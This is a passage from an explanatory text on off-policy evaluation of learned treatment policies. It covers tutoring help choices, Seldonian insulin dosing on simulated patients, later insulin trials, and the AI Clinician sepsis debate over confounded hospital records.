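| Biology | 62,464 | +9.8 ± 0.6 | +3.6 ± 0.7 |
| Chemistry | 43,364 | +4.5 ± 0.7 | +2.3 ± 1.0 |
| Physical science | 20,243 | +7.4 ± 1.0 | +2.6 ± 1.4 |
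| Earth science | 19,116 | +6.5 ± 1.0 | +3.5 ± 1.4 |
| Life science | 13,486 | +8.3 ± 1.1 | +4.3 ± 1.6 |
| Physics | 7,687 | +4.0 ± 1.6 | +1.1 ± 2.3 |

These margins are probably a little too narrow, because the average student contributed more than two sessions. Every course still shows a clear gain in second attempts, and all but physics show a clear gain in completed sessions.

For second attempts in biology, the offline prediction of 11.3 points was close to the live gain of 9.8. For completed sessions, the prediction was only 0.7 points, while the live gain was 3.6. This is probably because the offline figure measures the effect of changing one piece of help while the rest of the session stays random, whereas the policy chose all the help in the live test. Biology sessions averaged nearly four such choices, so if their effects add up, the prediction becomes about 2.7 points.

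Random help is also a weak baseline. In the offline evaluation, on biology questions that had a lesson paragraph, always showing the paragraph gave 61.5% correct second attempts, compared with 67.3% for the learned policy. A teacher's simple rule might therefore have captured much of the improvement over random help. Like Refraction's reward, these outcomes measure progress within the program, since students took no separate test of what they had learned.

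With this much data, Schmucker and colleagues could also test whether different students need different help, as the university tutor's selection method assumes. They tested about 7,500 pieces of help for a benefit from personalisation, and found a significant benefit for second attempts in three cases and for ability in one. The courses mostly test recall, and the researchers think personal differences may matter more for questions that require deeper understanding.

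Even with records from a million students, later students may not resemble the earlier ones. The records for five of the courses came from January to May, while their live test ran in June and July, when many schools are closed. How researchers filter the records also matters. Schmucker and colleagues left out sessions with fewer than five answered questions and estimated offline that 82.7% of biology sessions would be completed under the learned policy, with a margin of 1.3 points, but the live figure was 71.2%. The completion rate under random help fell by a similar amount, from 82.0% to 67.6%, so the offline estimates still ranked the two policies correctly.

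## Insulin dosing for simulated patients with diabetes

Too much insulin can kill a patient. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) applied high-confidence off-policy evaluation to mealtime insulin dosing, using only simulated patients with diabetes. They used a lower confidence bound to decide whether a patient's dosing rule could change.

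The 2015 algorithms used in the advertising work could guard only against a fall in the average return. In the insulin experiment, the user can name a particular harm, such as low blood sugar, and separately require that it not become more common.

### The dose formula

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so they have to inject it. Injecting too little leaves their blood sugar high, which harms them over the years, while injecting too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. Severe episodes of low blood sugar can triple a person's risk of dying within five years.

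A bolus calculator is a program in an insulin pump or on a phone that recommends a dose before each meal. The experiment used a simple formula:

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood sugar}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}.$$

Blood sugar is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), with a target of 108, and carbohydrate is in grams. The other two numbers differ from person to person. CR, the carbohydrate ratio, is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers. CF, the correction factor, is how far one unit lowers blood sugar. (The supplement prints CF's unit upside down, but the formula works only this way round.)

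Suppose a patient with a CF of 12 and a CR of 10 has a blood sugar of 144 and is about to eat 70 grams of carbohydrate. The correction is (144 − 108) / 12 = 3 units and the meal dose is 70 / 10 = 7 units, for a total of 10 units. With a CR of 8.5, the total would be 11.2 units. If 10 is the right CR for this patient, the extra insulin could push blood sugar too low.

Doctors cannot work out the best CR and CF from a patient's age and weight, so they start with an educated guess and adjust it. The experiment tested whether an algorithm could safely make such adjustments from the patient's records.

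### A new pair of parameters every day

The patients came from version 3.2 of T1DMS, a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. The main experiment used one of its ten adults, adult#003. Each day the patient ate three meals of random size at random times. The background insulin that works between meals stayed constant.

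Thomas and colleagues assumed that a doctor had proposed a range for each parameter, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. The logging policy drew a new pair at random from these ranges each day and used it for all three meals. This variation makes the evaluation possible, because if the patient had used the same pair every day, the records would contain no data on any other pair.

A trajectory here is one day, with a blood sugar reading $g$ for every minute. Each reading gets a penalty, and the day's return is the average:

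$$-\frac{(g-108)^2}{1623}\ \text{ if } g<108,\qquad -\frac{(g-108)^2}{3246}\ \text{ if } g\ge 108.$$

Low readings therefore receive twice the penalty of high readings at the same distance from the target. The penalty is 0.89 for a minute at 70 and 0.44 for a minute at 146. A second score, used only for the safety requirement, includes only the penalties for readings below 108. The researchers call its average the prevalence of low blood sugar.

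The algorithm could choose from 27 candidate policies. Each one also draws a new CR and CF every day, but from a rectangle with a quarter of the original area, such as a CR of 9.75 to 11 and a CF of 12.5 to 15. A doctor can understand such a policy at a glance, but could not do the same with a neural network.

### One weight per day

In earlier cases, a trajectory's importance weight was a product over all its decisions. Here the only random choice is the day's pair, because the formula then fixes every dose, so the weight is a single ratio of probability densities. It is 4 if the recorded pair falls inside the candidate's rectangle and 0 otherwise.

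If the logging policy and the candidate had instead drawn a new pair before every meal, only one day in 64 would match the candidate at all three meals, and that day's weight would be 64.

The algorithm also drops the days with zero weight and rescales the others so that each remaining day counts once. The estimate is then the average over the matching days, those whose pair fell inside the rectangle, much like Yahoo's replay of random news articles. After 75 days, each candidate has about 19 matching days.

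Blood sugar varies so much from day to day that small differences are hard to detect in 19 days of data. Thomas and colleagues reduced this noise with a control variate. They predicted each day's result with a second, deliberately inaccurate version of the simulator, and the algorithm used the predictions to cancel out part of the variation caused by that day's circumstances. Choosing doses from these predictions would have been dangerous, because the best parameters under the inaccurate simulator caused frequent low blood sugar in the actual patient. The algorithm used the predictions only to reduce the variance of its estimate, as the doubly robust method does. The results were similar but somewhat weaker without them.

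### Testing 27 candidates at once

With $l$ candidates and $\delta$ set at 5%, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each candidate, it averages the low-blood-sugar score over the matching days and computes a lower bound with Student's t-test, allowing an error of $\delta/(l+1)$.
2. It computes an upper bound on the same score for the logging policy, using all the days and the same error.
3. It keeps the candidates whose lower bound is at least as high as that upper bound.
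4. From these, it returns the one with the highest estimated overall return. If there are none, it returns "No Solution Found" and the patient keeps the old policy.

With 27 candidates, there are 28 bounds, each with an error probability of about 0.18%. The union bound keeps the probability of any error at 5% or less. On a large sample, this stricter level raises the t-test's multiplier from 1.645 to about 2.9, so a bound of the same width needs about three times as much data.

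The Adobe algorithm avoided that problem by testing a single candidate on separate data. But choosing the candidate with one-fifth of the data would mean using only 15 of the 75 days, or about four matching days per rectangle.

The last step relies on a point estimate, so a policy that passes has a guarantee about low blood sugar but not about the overall return.

All the data come from one patient, so the certificate applies to that patient, whereas most clinical trial results apply to an average across many patients.

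### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it limits the probability of returning a solution with a harmful property that its user has defined. Write $D$ for the data, $a(D)$ for the solution that the algorithm returns, and $g$ for a measure that is above zero when the solution is unacceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

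$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

For insulin, $g$ is the old policy's average low-blood-sugar score minus the new policy's. The scores are negative, so $g$ is positive when the new policy makes low blood sugar more common. A user can set several such requirements, each with its own $\delta$.

Like any confidence level, this 95% probability describes the procedure, not the patient's chance of avoiding an episode.

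Returning "No Solution Found" always counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that never returns anything else is Seldonian but useless.

The insulin algorithm is only *quasi-Seldonian* because it relies on the t-test, which is approximate. Thomas and colleagues chose the t-test because exact bounds would need far more data than one patient can provide. They point out that medical researchers routinely use it even when the stakes are high. They also reject calling such an algorithm Seldonian "for normally distributed data", since users will seldom have such data.

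The researchers give two reasons for not simply increasing the penalty for low blood sugar. First, nobody knows in advance how large the penalty must be to prevent harm without making the treatment worse in other ways. Second, whatever the penalty, an algorithm working from limited data can return a policy that scores badly by the algorithm's own measure.

With a separate requirement, the user also needs to know less. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page by the same group, explains that a doctor could mark the past blood sugar charts that show a harmful low without knowing which values of CR and CF cause it.

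The researchers also applied the approach outside medicine, using records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian approach kept the gap within the chosen limit of 0.05.

### Results over 200 trials

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials on adult#003 with 5 to 365 days of data. They compared the algorithm with a version that had no safety requirement and always output the candidate with the highest estimated return.

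The algorithm with the safety test approved its first changes after about one month of data and approved them frequently from about 75 days. With five to six months of data (the supplement gives both "5 months" and "roughly 180 days"), it changed the policy in every trial. None of the approved changes increased the prevalence of low blood sugar. If the true error rate at a given amount of data were 1.5%, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 200 trials, so the rate was probably well under the permitted 5%. Without the control variate there were some errors, but the rate was still far below 5%.

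The version without the test often made low blood sugar more common when it had little data, even though its return penalised low readings, but by about 75 days it did so in no more than about 5% of trials. The test therefore mattered most in the first two and a half months, when it mostly left the dosing unchanged. The researchers take this as evidence that the safety requirement caused little unnecessary delay, because the algorithm began changing the dosing at about the time this became safe. A doctor could not have known in advance that 75 days of data would be enough for this patient.

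The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the confidence bound. Besides lacking the bound, the version without the test had no requirement on low blood sugar and could not keep the old policy. A useful third version would have changed the policy only when the point estimate for low blood sugar improved. In the SEA experiments on search rankings, a similar version without bounds made no unsafe switches.

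The benefits were modest, partly because this patient was already doing well. Under the old policy, blood sugar averaged 112 and was at or below 70 about 1% of the time, or 15 minutes a day. Every approved change reduced the time at or below 70. Average blood sugar rose slightly, and the time above 180 often increased, which the requirement did not forbid.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with other definitions of harm, using 32 trials for each.

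| What must not get worse | Result for adult#003 |
|---|---|
| Time at or below 70 | Safe changes, but they needed more data |
| Time at or above 180 | "No Solution Found" in every trial |
| Overall return | Changes only when the return would improve |

The first requirement needs more data because it treats all readings above 70 alike. The original score also uses readings between 70 and 108, so it gets information from more of each day.

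For the second requirement, Thomas and colleagues checked all 27 candidates and found that each one either increased the time with high blood sugar or lowered the overall return. They describe making no change as ideal. But the algorithm as printed does not require the overall return to improve, so a candidate that reduced high blood sugar but lowered the return could have passed. Perhaps the differences between candidates were too small to detect within a year.

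The third requirement gives the clearest evidence for the bound itself, because both versions then have the same goal. The version without the test sometimes lowered the return it was meant to raise.

The researchers also tested all four requirements on all ten simulated adults, using the same starting ranges for everyone even though these suited some patients badly. The error rate stayed well below 5% in every case. Under the requirement that time above 180 not increase, the algorithm usually left the policy unchanged for eight of the ten patients. In a further test, the algorithm reduced both low and high blood sugar for adult#003 from a much worse starting range, with a CR of 20 to 30 and a CF of 5 to 10.

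### An average can hide a severe episode

The certificate covers the average of a penalty that counts every glucose reading below 108, including healthy ones. An hour at 80 adds about as much to the penalty as 14 minutes at 50, a level that doctors consider clinically significant. A new policy could therefore remove an hour at 80, add ten minutes at 50 and still pass.

A doctor could define the harm more strictly, for example by scoring a day −1 if it contains a severe episode and 0 otherwise, but comparing policies on rare events takes far more data. Suppose severe episodes occur on one day in 100 under the old policy and one day in 200 under a candidate. If the recorded rates equalled the true ones, the candidate would pass only after about 19,600 days, or 54 years. The simulated patients got results within months because their score used information from every day.

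Thomas and colleagues leave the definition of harm to medical experts. They ask, for instance, whether slightly more time with mildly low blood sugar is acceptable if it means much less time with high blood sugar. They also say that no treatment can rule out low blood sugar, so requiring that it never occur would block every policy.

### When one day affects the next

The t-test treats days as independent, but a real patient's illness may last a week, and insulin taken for a late dinner can still be working after midnight. The supplement mentions a longer-lasting effect, in which repeated moderate blood sugar lows make the next one harder to notice.

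One problem with dependence between days is that the records contain less information than the number of days suggests. If each day's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, and the correlation fades steadily after that, 75 days give about as much information about an average as 40 independent days. Bounds that treat the days as independent would therefore be too tight.

The second problem would remain even with unlimited data. The weight depends only on how likely each policy was to choose that day's parameters. If yesterday's parameters affect today's blood sugar, the matching days do not show what would happen if the patient followed the candidate every day. A week of slightly high doses could be more dangerous than seven such days scattered over a month. Weighting whole weeks would address this, but only about one week in 16,000 would match a candidate on all seven days.

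Thomas and colleagues state the independence assumption when they describe their algorithm, but they do not discuss it in their list of considerations for clinical use. They recommend more realistic simulations that include physical activity and the delay before a pump registers the effect of an injection.

### The risk of random dosing

Collecting the data may be unsafe even if the final change is safe. The doctor's range includes CR values near 8.5, which cause frequent low blood sugar in adult#003, and the logging policy keeps using them until the algorithm approves a change. A researcher quoted in The Engineer's *Reinforcement learning shows promise for diabetes dosing* similarly objects that trial-and-error methods could give real patients unsafe doses. The researcher's group instead used 30 virtual patients to test methods that learn from existing records.

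Thomas and colleagues answer that improvement is impossible without some variation. The doctor sets limits on the variation that the algorithm may never exceed, and the algorithm could also use gentler forms of variation than a uniform draw. They argue that the limits alone don't explain the good safety record, since the version without the test had the same limits and still caused harm.

Random dosing also makes the baseline easier to beat. The candidate has to match the average of all the pairs in the doctor's range, including the dangerous ones. Without the experiment, the doctor might have chosen a single pair from the middle of the range, which would give a CR of 9.75, close to the best value of about 10. A candidate could pass the test and still be worse than that single pair.

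The researchers call the experiment a proof of principle and write that neither version of their algorithm is meant for direct clinical use. A clinical version would need a better formula that accounts for exercise and for insulin still active from earlier injections, and it might also adjust the background insulin. They recommend further simulations with the exact formula, algorithm and definition of harm that doctors intend to use. Stanford News reported in 2019 that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

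### Trials with real patients

Other researchers have since tried learned dosing policies on patients. In their published accounts, they rely on simulations, expert review and doctors who can overrule the system. They do not describe using a lower bound on a policy's performance, computed from past records, to decide whether a trial could begin.

People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin but respond to it poorly, and some need injections. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a system called RL-DITR to treat 16 hospital patients in Shanghai. They trained it on the records of 12,981 patients. One part of the system predicts how a patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin, and the other learns doses that do well according to those predictions while staying close to what doctors prescribed.

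They used weighted importance sampling to compare this policy with other methods, which gave point estimates. The doctors in the records had not randomised their doses, so the weights depended on estimates of how likely the doctors were to give each dose.

Expert review played a larger part in preparing for the trial. In one comparison, a panel of three specialists recommended doses for 40 patients. RL-DITR's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years of experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. Specialists then tried the system at the bedside before the trial started.

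The trial lasted up to five days for each patient. Doctors reviewed the recommendations twice a day and accepted 90.2% of them. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 mg/dL) between the first and last 24 hours. The share of time patients spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while the share below 70 barely changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%. No patient had severely low blood sugar.

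Those results are encouraging for safety, but they are little evidence of whether the system is better than a doctor, because there was no control group. The patients were in hospital to get their blood sugar under control and ate standard meals. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues assumed that doctors' adjustments would lower average blood sugar by 2.5 millimoles per litre, from about 11, which is the same fall they observed.

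*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a related system. The trial assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes either to the system or to a control group under senior specialists. The paper does not describe the system as reinforcement learning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had built it from health records with machine learning, as described in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*.

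Patients treated with the system spent 76.4% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 73.6% for the specialists' patients. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0.

Here the decision did depend on a lower bound. Ying and colleagues had said in advance that they would call the system "noninferior" if the lower end of the interval was above −6 points, and it was −2.7. But the bound came from the live test itself, so it could not have protected the patients in that test. The condition was also looser than a deployment test, since it would accept a system that kept patients in the target range for up to 86 minutes less per day. The system would have failed a test that used the specialists' own results as the baseline. Doctors reviewed its recommendations and accepted 98.9% of them, so the result applies to the system under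 medical supervision.

For type 1 diabetes, some researchers have worked on the same two parameters as the 2019 experiment. *Advanced decision support system for individuals with diabetes* (2024) uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to track changes in a patient's best settings, and reports simulated and clinical results. *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, by Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, describes a small trial of doses for two situations that the 2019 formula does not account for.

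Another trial tests a reinforcement learning program that gives extra insulin around meals as part of an automatic pump system. According to the registry entry in Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, it was due to start in February 2025 with 16 adults, each of whom would use the pump both with and without the program. This crossover design compares each person with themselves, which helps in such a small trial.

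Much of the recent work has not reached patients. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (Panagiotou, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a dose adviser for type 1 and type 2 diabetes on simulated patients. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) developed a dosing model from continuous glucose monitor readings.

*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, suggests that machine learning may at first help proven pump controllers run with less computation instead of replacing them. In one small crossover trial, a neural network kept patients' glucose in the target range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established controller, and needed a sixth of the computation.

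*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) comes closest to a deployment test on real records. It describes GLUCOSE, an insulin dosing policy learned from the records of 5,228 patients. On 649 patients from a separate dataset, the policy's estimated average reward was −0.63 (interval −0.74 to −0.52), compared with −1.02 for the clinicians (interval −1.16 to −0.89). The lower end of GLUCOSE's interval is above the upper end of the clinicians', which is the condition that the 2019 algorithm applies to low blood sugar.

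However, that comparison is only as accurate as the estimate of what would have happened under doses the patients did not receive. The later checks compared the policy's doses with clinicians' doses and assessed their safety and acceptability. They did not use the interval to decide whether patients should receive the policy's doses.

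## Sepsis treatment chosen from hospital records

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Intensive care doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that tighten blood vessels and raise blood pressure), or both. Too much of either can be harmful, and nobody knows the right balance for an individual patient, so treatment varies widely.

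*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy for these doses learned from hospital records. The researchers used a 95% lower confidence bound to choose the policy from 500 candidates, then estimated its value on a second set of real records. They did not use it to treat any patients in the study.

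### Five hundred candidates

The records came from two American databases.

| | MIMIC-III | eRI |
|---|---|---|
| Used for | Training and choosing the policy | Final test |
| Admissions with sepsis | 17,083 | 79,073 |
| Source | Five intensive care units at one Boston hospital | 128 hospitals |
| Deaths in hospital | 11.3% | 16.4% |

A trajectory covers up to 72 hours of one patient's stay, in four-hour steps. Each step has 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, which a clustering algorithm used to assign the step to one of 750 states. Each of the 25 possible actions combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The return is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, discounted by 1% per step.

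To build a policy, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. They then calculated which action in each state gave the highest expected return. They did this 500 times, each time training on a random 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions and evaluating the policy on the other 20%, or about 3,400.

The researchers evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling. To avoid giving most patients a weight of zero, they assumed that the policy would take its preferred action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time. This assumption adds little information because, with the 1% divided equally among the 24 actions, a single departure from the preferred action typically makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller.

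The researchers used the bootstrap to turn these estimates into lower bounds, then chose the policy with the highest bound. This approach had approved bad policies far too often in Thomas's early experiments. With 500 candidates, each bound would need an error rate of 0.01% to keep the overall error rate at 5%. Komorowski and colleagues report that the best lower bound consistently exceeded the upper bound for the doctors' policy once they had built enough models. But the highest of many noisy bounds tends to rise as the number of models grows, even if all the policies are equally good.

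The second database addresses this problem because it was not used to choose the policy. On that database, the chosen policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, with the middle half of the bootstrap estimates between 84.3 and 87.7. The doctors' policy had a median of 56.9, with the middle half between 54.7 and 58.8.

A gain that large is hard to believe. With 16.4% of patients dying, the average return before discounting is 67.2, so the doctors' 56.9 implies that discounting reduces returns by about 15%. At the same discount, a policy under which nobody died would score 84.7, so the AI Clinician's 84.5 implies almost no deaths. Even without discounting, a score of 84.5 would imply a mortality of 7.8%, less than half the doctors' rate.

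### Doctors do not record their probabilities

Bing and Yahoo chose at random and knew the probability of each choice. Hospital records don't include the probability of each treatment, so Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate how likely doctors were to take each action in each state. With 750 states and 25 actions, they had to estimate 18,750 probabilities from roughly 197,000 decisions in the training records, or about ten decisions per probability. Errors in these estimates multiply over a trajectory, so if each estimated probability is 10% too low, a patient's importance weight after 14 steps is 4.4 times too large.

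To test how much the grouping of patients mattered, the researchers kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways. The AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of these estimates. In the other third, an equally reasonable grouping removed the clear advantage.

Better estimates of the doctors' behaviour would reduce these errors, but they can't make up for information missing from the records. Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state and a drug has no effect on any of them. To their doctors, 300 of them look worse, perhaps because their skin is mottled, but nobody records this. Of these 300, 40% will die, compared with 10% of the other 700. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the 300 who look worse and to 20% of the rest.

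| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 380 | 110 | 28.9% |
| Not given the drug | 620 | 80 | 12.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 190 | 19.0% |

A candidate policy that never gives the drug has a true survival rate of 81%, the same as under the doctors, because the drug does nothing. In the records, patients in this state have a 62% chance of not getting the drug, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.62. The estimated survival rate is then 87.1%, and the policy appears to save six more patients in every hundred than the doctors do.

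More data makes the mistake look more certain. The table shows the typical 95% lower bound on the candidate's survival rate, computed with the normal approximation.

| Recorded patients | Lower bound | Passes against the 81% baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.1% | No |
| 1,000 | 84.9% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 86.4% | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 87.0% | Yes |

With 100 patients, the bound is below the true value only because it is so loose. As the data grow, the bound approaches 87.1%, which is not the true value. An exact bound would also approach 87.1%, but more slowly.

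The candidate policy could even be harmful. If the drug prevented a quarter of the deaths among patients who received it, withholding it would raise mortality from about 16% to 19%, but the policy's estimated mortality would still be 12.9%.

If someone had recorded the sign, untreated patients who looked worse would have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1.25, which gives the correct mortality of 19%. The AI Clinician's 48 variables include many signs of severity, so its hidden differences may be smaller than in this example. But grouping the readings into 750 states also hides some recorded differences, since patients in the same state can still differ in how ill they are.

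### Twenty-five matching patients

Months before the AI Clinician paper came out, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) described how such evaluations can mislead. Komorowski and two of his AI Clinician co-authors also co-wrote it. The team learned a similar sepsis policy from 19,275 MIMIC-III patients, also with 750 states and 25 actions, and evaluated it on 3,855 other patients.

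On average, only 25 of those 3,855 patients had a weight above zero. Gottesman and colleagues call this number the effective sample size, but the usual formula gives a lower number when the weights are unequal. Even with equal weights, a mortality estimate from 25 patients has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13.

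A policy that always took the doctors' most common action did only somewhat better, with 167 matching patients and an average stay of six steps. So the problem came from long stays as well as unusual recommendations. If doctors took the recommended action half the time at each of 13 steps, only about ten of the 79,073 admissions in eRI would match throughout.

One of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' own. Its estimate for that policy used only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. This is the same error as in the example above. The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

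Small technical choices also changed the policy itself. In a simpler version with 100 states, Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

The AI Clinician paper also supported its policy with the finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for their own policy, for random treatment and for no treatment, and all three plots had a similar U shape. Most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest doses in the records, so the difference mainly measures how much the patient received, and sicker patients get larger doses and die more often.

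### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In 2019, Jeter and three colleagues published a critique of the method. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), they warned that it might recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. Many of these patients die, so their usual treatments have consistently low returns. A rare treatment may have a high estimated return simply because a few patients who received it happened to survive. Gottesman and colleagues had seen a similar problem with their own policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for very ill patients.

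Jeter and colleagues also found that giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that weighted importance sampling evaluates such a policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that this could not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. It would have given eRI patients vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in the records.

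This reply shows that the AI Clinician is not effectively a no-treatment policy, but it leaves open whether the patients who carried most of the weight were as ill as the rest. The researchers could have checked this by comparing the illness severity and length of stay of heavily weighted patients with those of the other patients.

Their other answers have similar limits:

- They had restricted the policy to fairly common actions. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But a few steps with actions as rare as 5% leave very few matching patients.
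- Their model of patients predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This supports the model's account of the doctors' treatment, but not its predictions for a policy that nobody had followed.
- They acknowledged that weighted importance sampling and its bootstrap intervals may be biased, but noted that the estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the right answer as data grow. With an unrecorded cause, it approaches the wrong one.

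Komorowski and colleagues also objected, with good reason, that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. That sample leaves out patients who never started one or both treatments, and deciding whether to start a drug at all is one of the hardest parts of treatment. Komorowski and colleagues stressed that they had published a proof of concept and that the system was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment.

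Gottesman and Komorowski, who were on opposite sides of the debate, published *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* with five others in 2019. One of the paper's main questions for readers of such studies is whether the AI had access to every variable that influenced the doctors. Palmer (2019) made the same point about the AI Clinician's recommendation to give less fluid, because it was hard to tell whether less fluid improves survival or whether patients who needed less fluid were already more likely to survive.

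A more recent criticism is that the data use four-hour steps, while doctors do not make decisions on a fixed schedule. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial from 2026, found that policies trained on fixed time steps can adapt poorly to irregular ones. Evaluating a policy on records with the same fixed steps cannot reveal this problem, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

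### From records to the bedside

Researchers at Imperial College London later studied the system's safety and its effect on doctors. Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) reported an experiment that used 24 patient scenarios to measure how the system's suggestions changed doctors' prescriptions.

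A later experiment put doctors in a simulated intensive care unit with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and vasopressors before and after seeing AI advice, some of it deliberately unsafe. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports that doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 cases (46%). Most doctors promptly rejected the unsafe advice. These experiments tested how doctors respond to the system and can't establish whether its doses help patients survive.

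Imperial also planned two studies with current patients. In the first, called XP1, the system processed recent patients' data, and off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations. According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, the doctors treating those patients did not see the results.

The second study, XP2, would run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units in London. Doctors would say whether each suggested dose seemed right and whether it would change their prescription. The study would enrol 64 participants and test whether the system works reliably on a ward, in preparation for a large randomised trial. Two copies of its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* and MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, still list it as not yet recruiting. Eight years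 after the original paper, there seems to be no published report of the AI Clinician's policy being used to treat patients under trial conditions.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated an AI system's recommendations on the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations improved on the doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors might most want help, so a good average isn't enough.

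The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians advice on six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. Always following the advice would have lowered that to 31.8%, so the physicians' own judgement made up for a weak policy, at least in this exercise.

### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the much narrower question of when to start vasopressin in septic shock, which is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually start with one vasopressor, norepinephrine, and may later add vasopressin as a second, but there is little evidence on when to add it. The learned rule decides only whether to start vasopressin, each hour for up to 120 hours.

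The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five University of California hospitals. They evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from three outside datasets.

| Outside dataset | Patients | Hospitals | Doctors started vasopressin | Rule would start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, Boston | 3,056 | 1 | 47% | 87% |
| eICU-CRD, across the US | 910 | 208 | 20% | 89% |
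| UPMC, Pennsylvania | 6,251 | 18 | 24% | 87% |

The rule would start vasopressin in 87% of the outside patients, while their doctors started it in 31%. The rule would usually start it earlier in the illness and at a lower dose of norepinephrine.

Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to compare the rule's average reward with the doctors'. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood during shock. In the validation data, the rule's estimated advantage was 31 points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52, so the rule would pass a deployment test that required the lower end to be above zero. On the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimate was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so the rule would fail the same test.

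In a separate analysis, the researchers compared hours when doctors' treatment agreed with the rule with hours when it did not. After they adjusted for recorded differences between patients, agreement was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This study improves on the AI Clinician. Its yes-or-no decision is easier to evaluate than the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations, and its hourly rewards give more frequent information than a single outcome at the end. The researchers also tested how sensitive their mortality result was to causes missing from the data.

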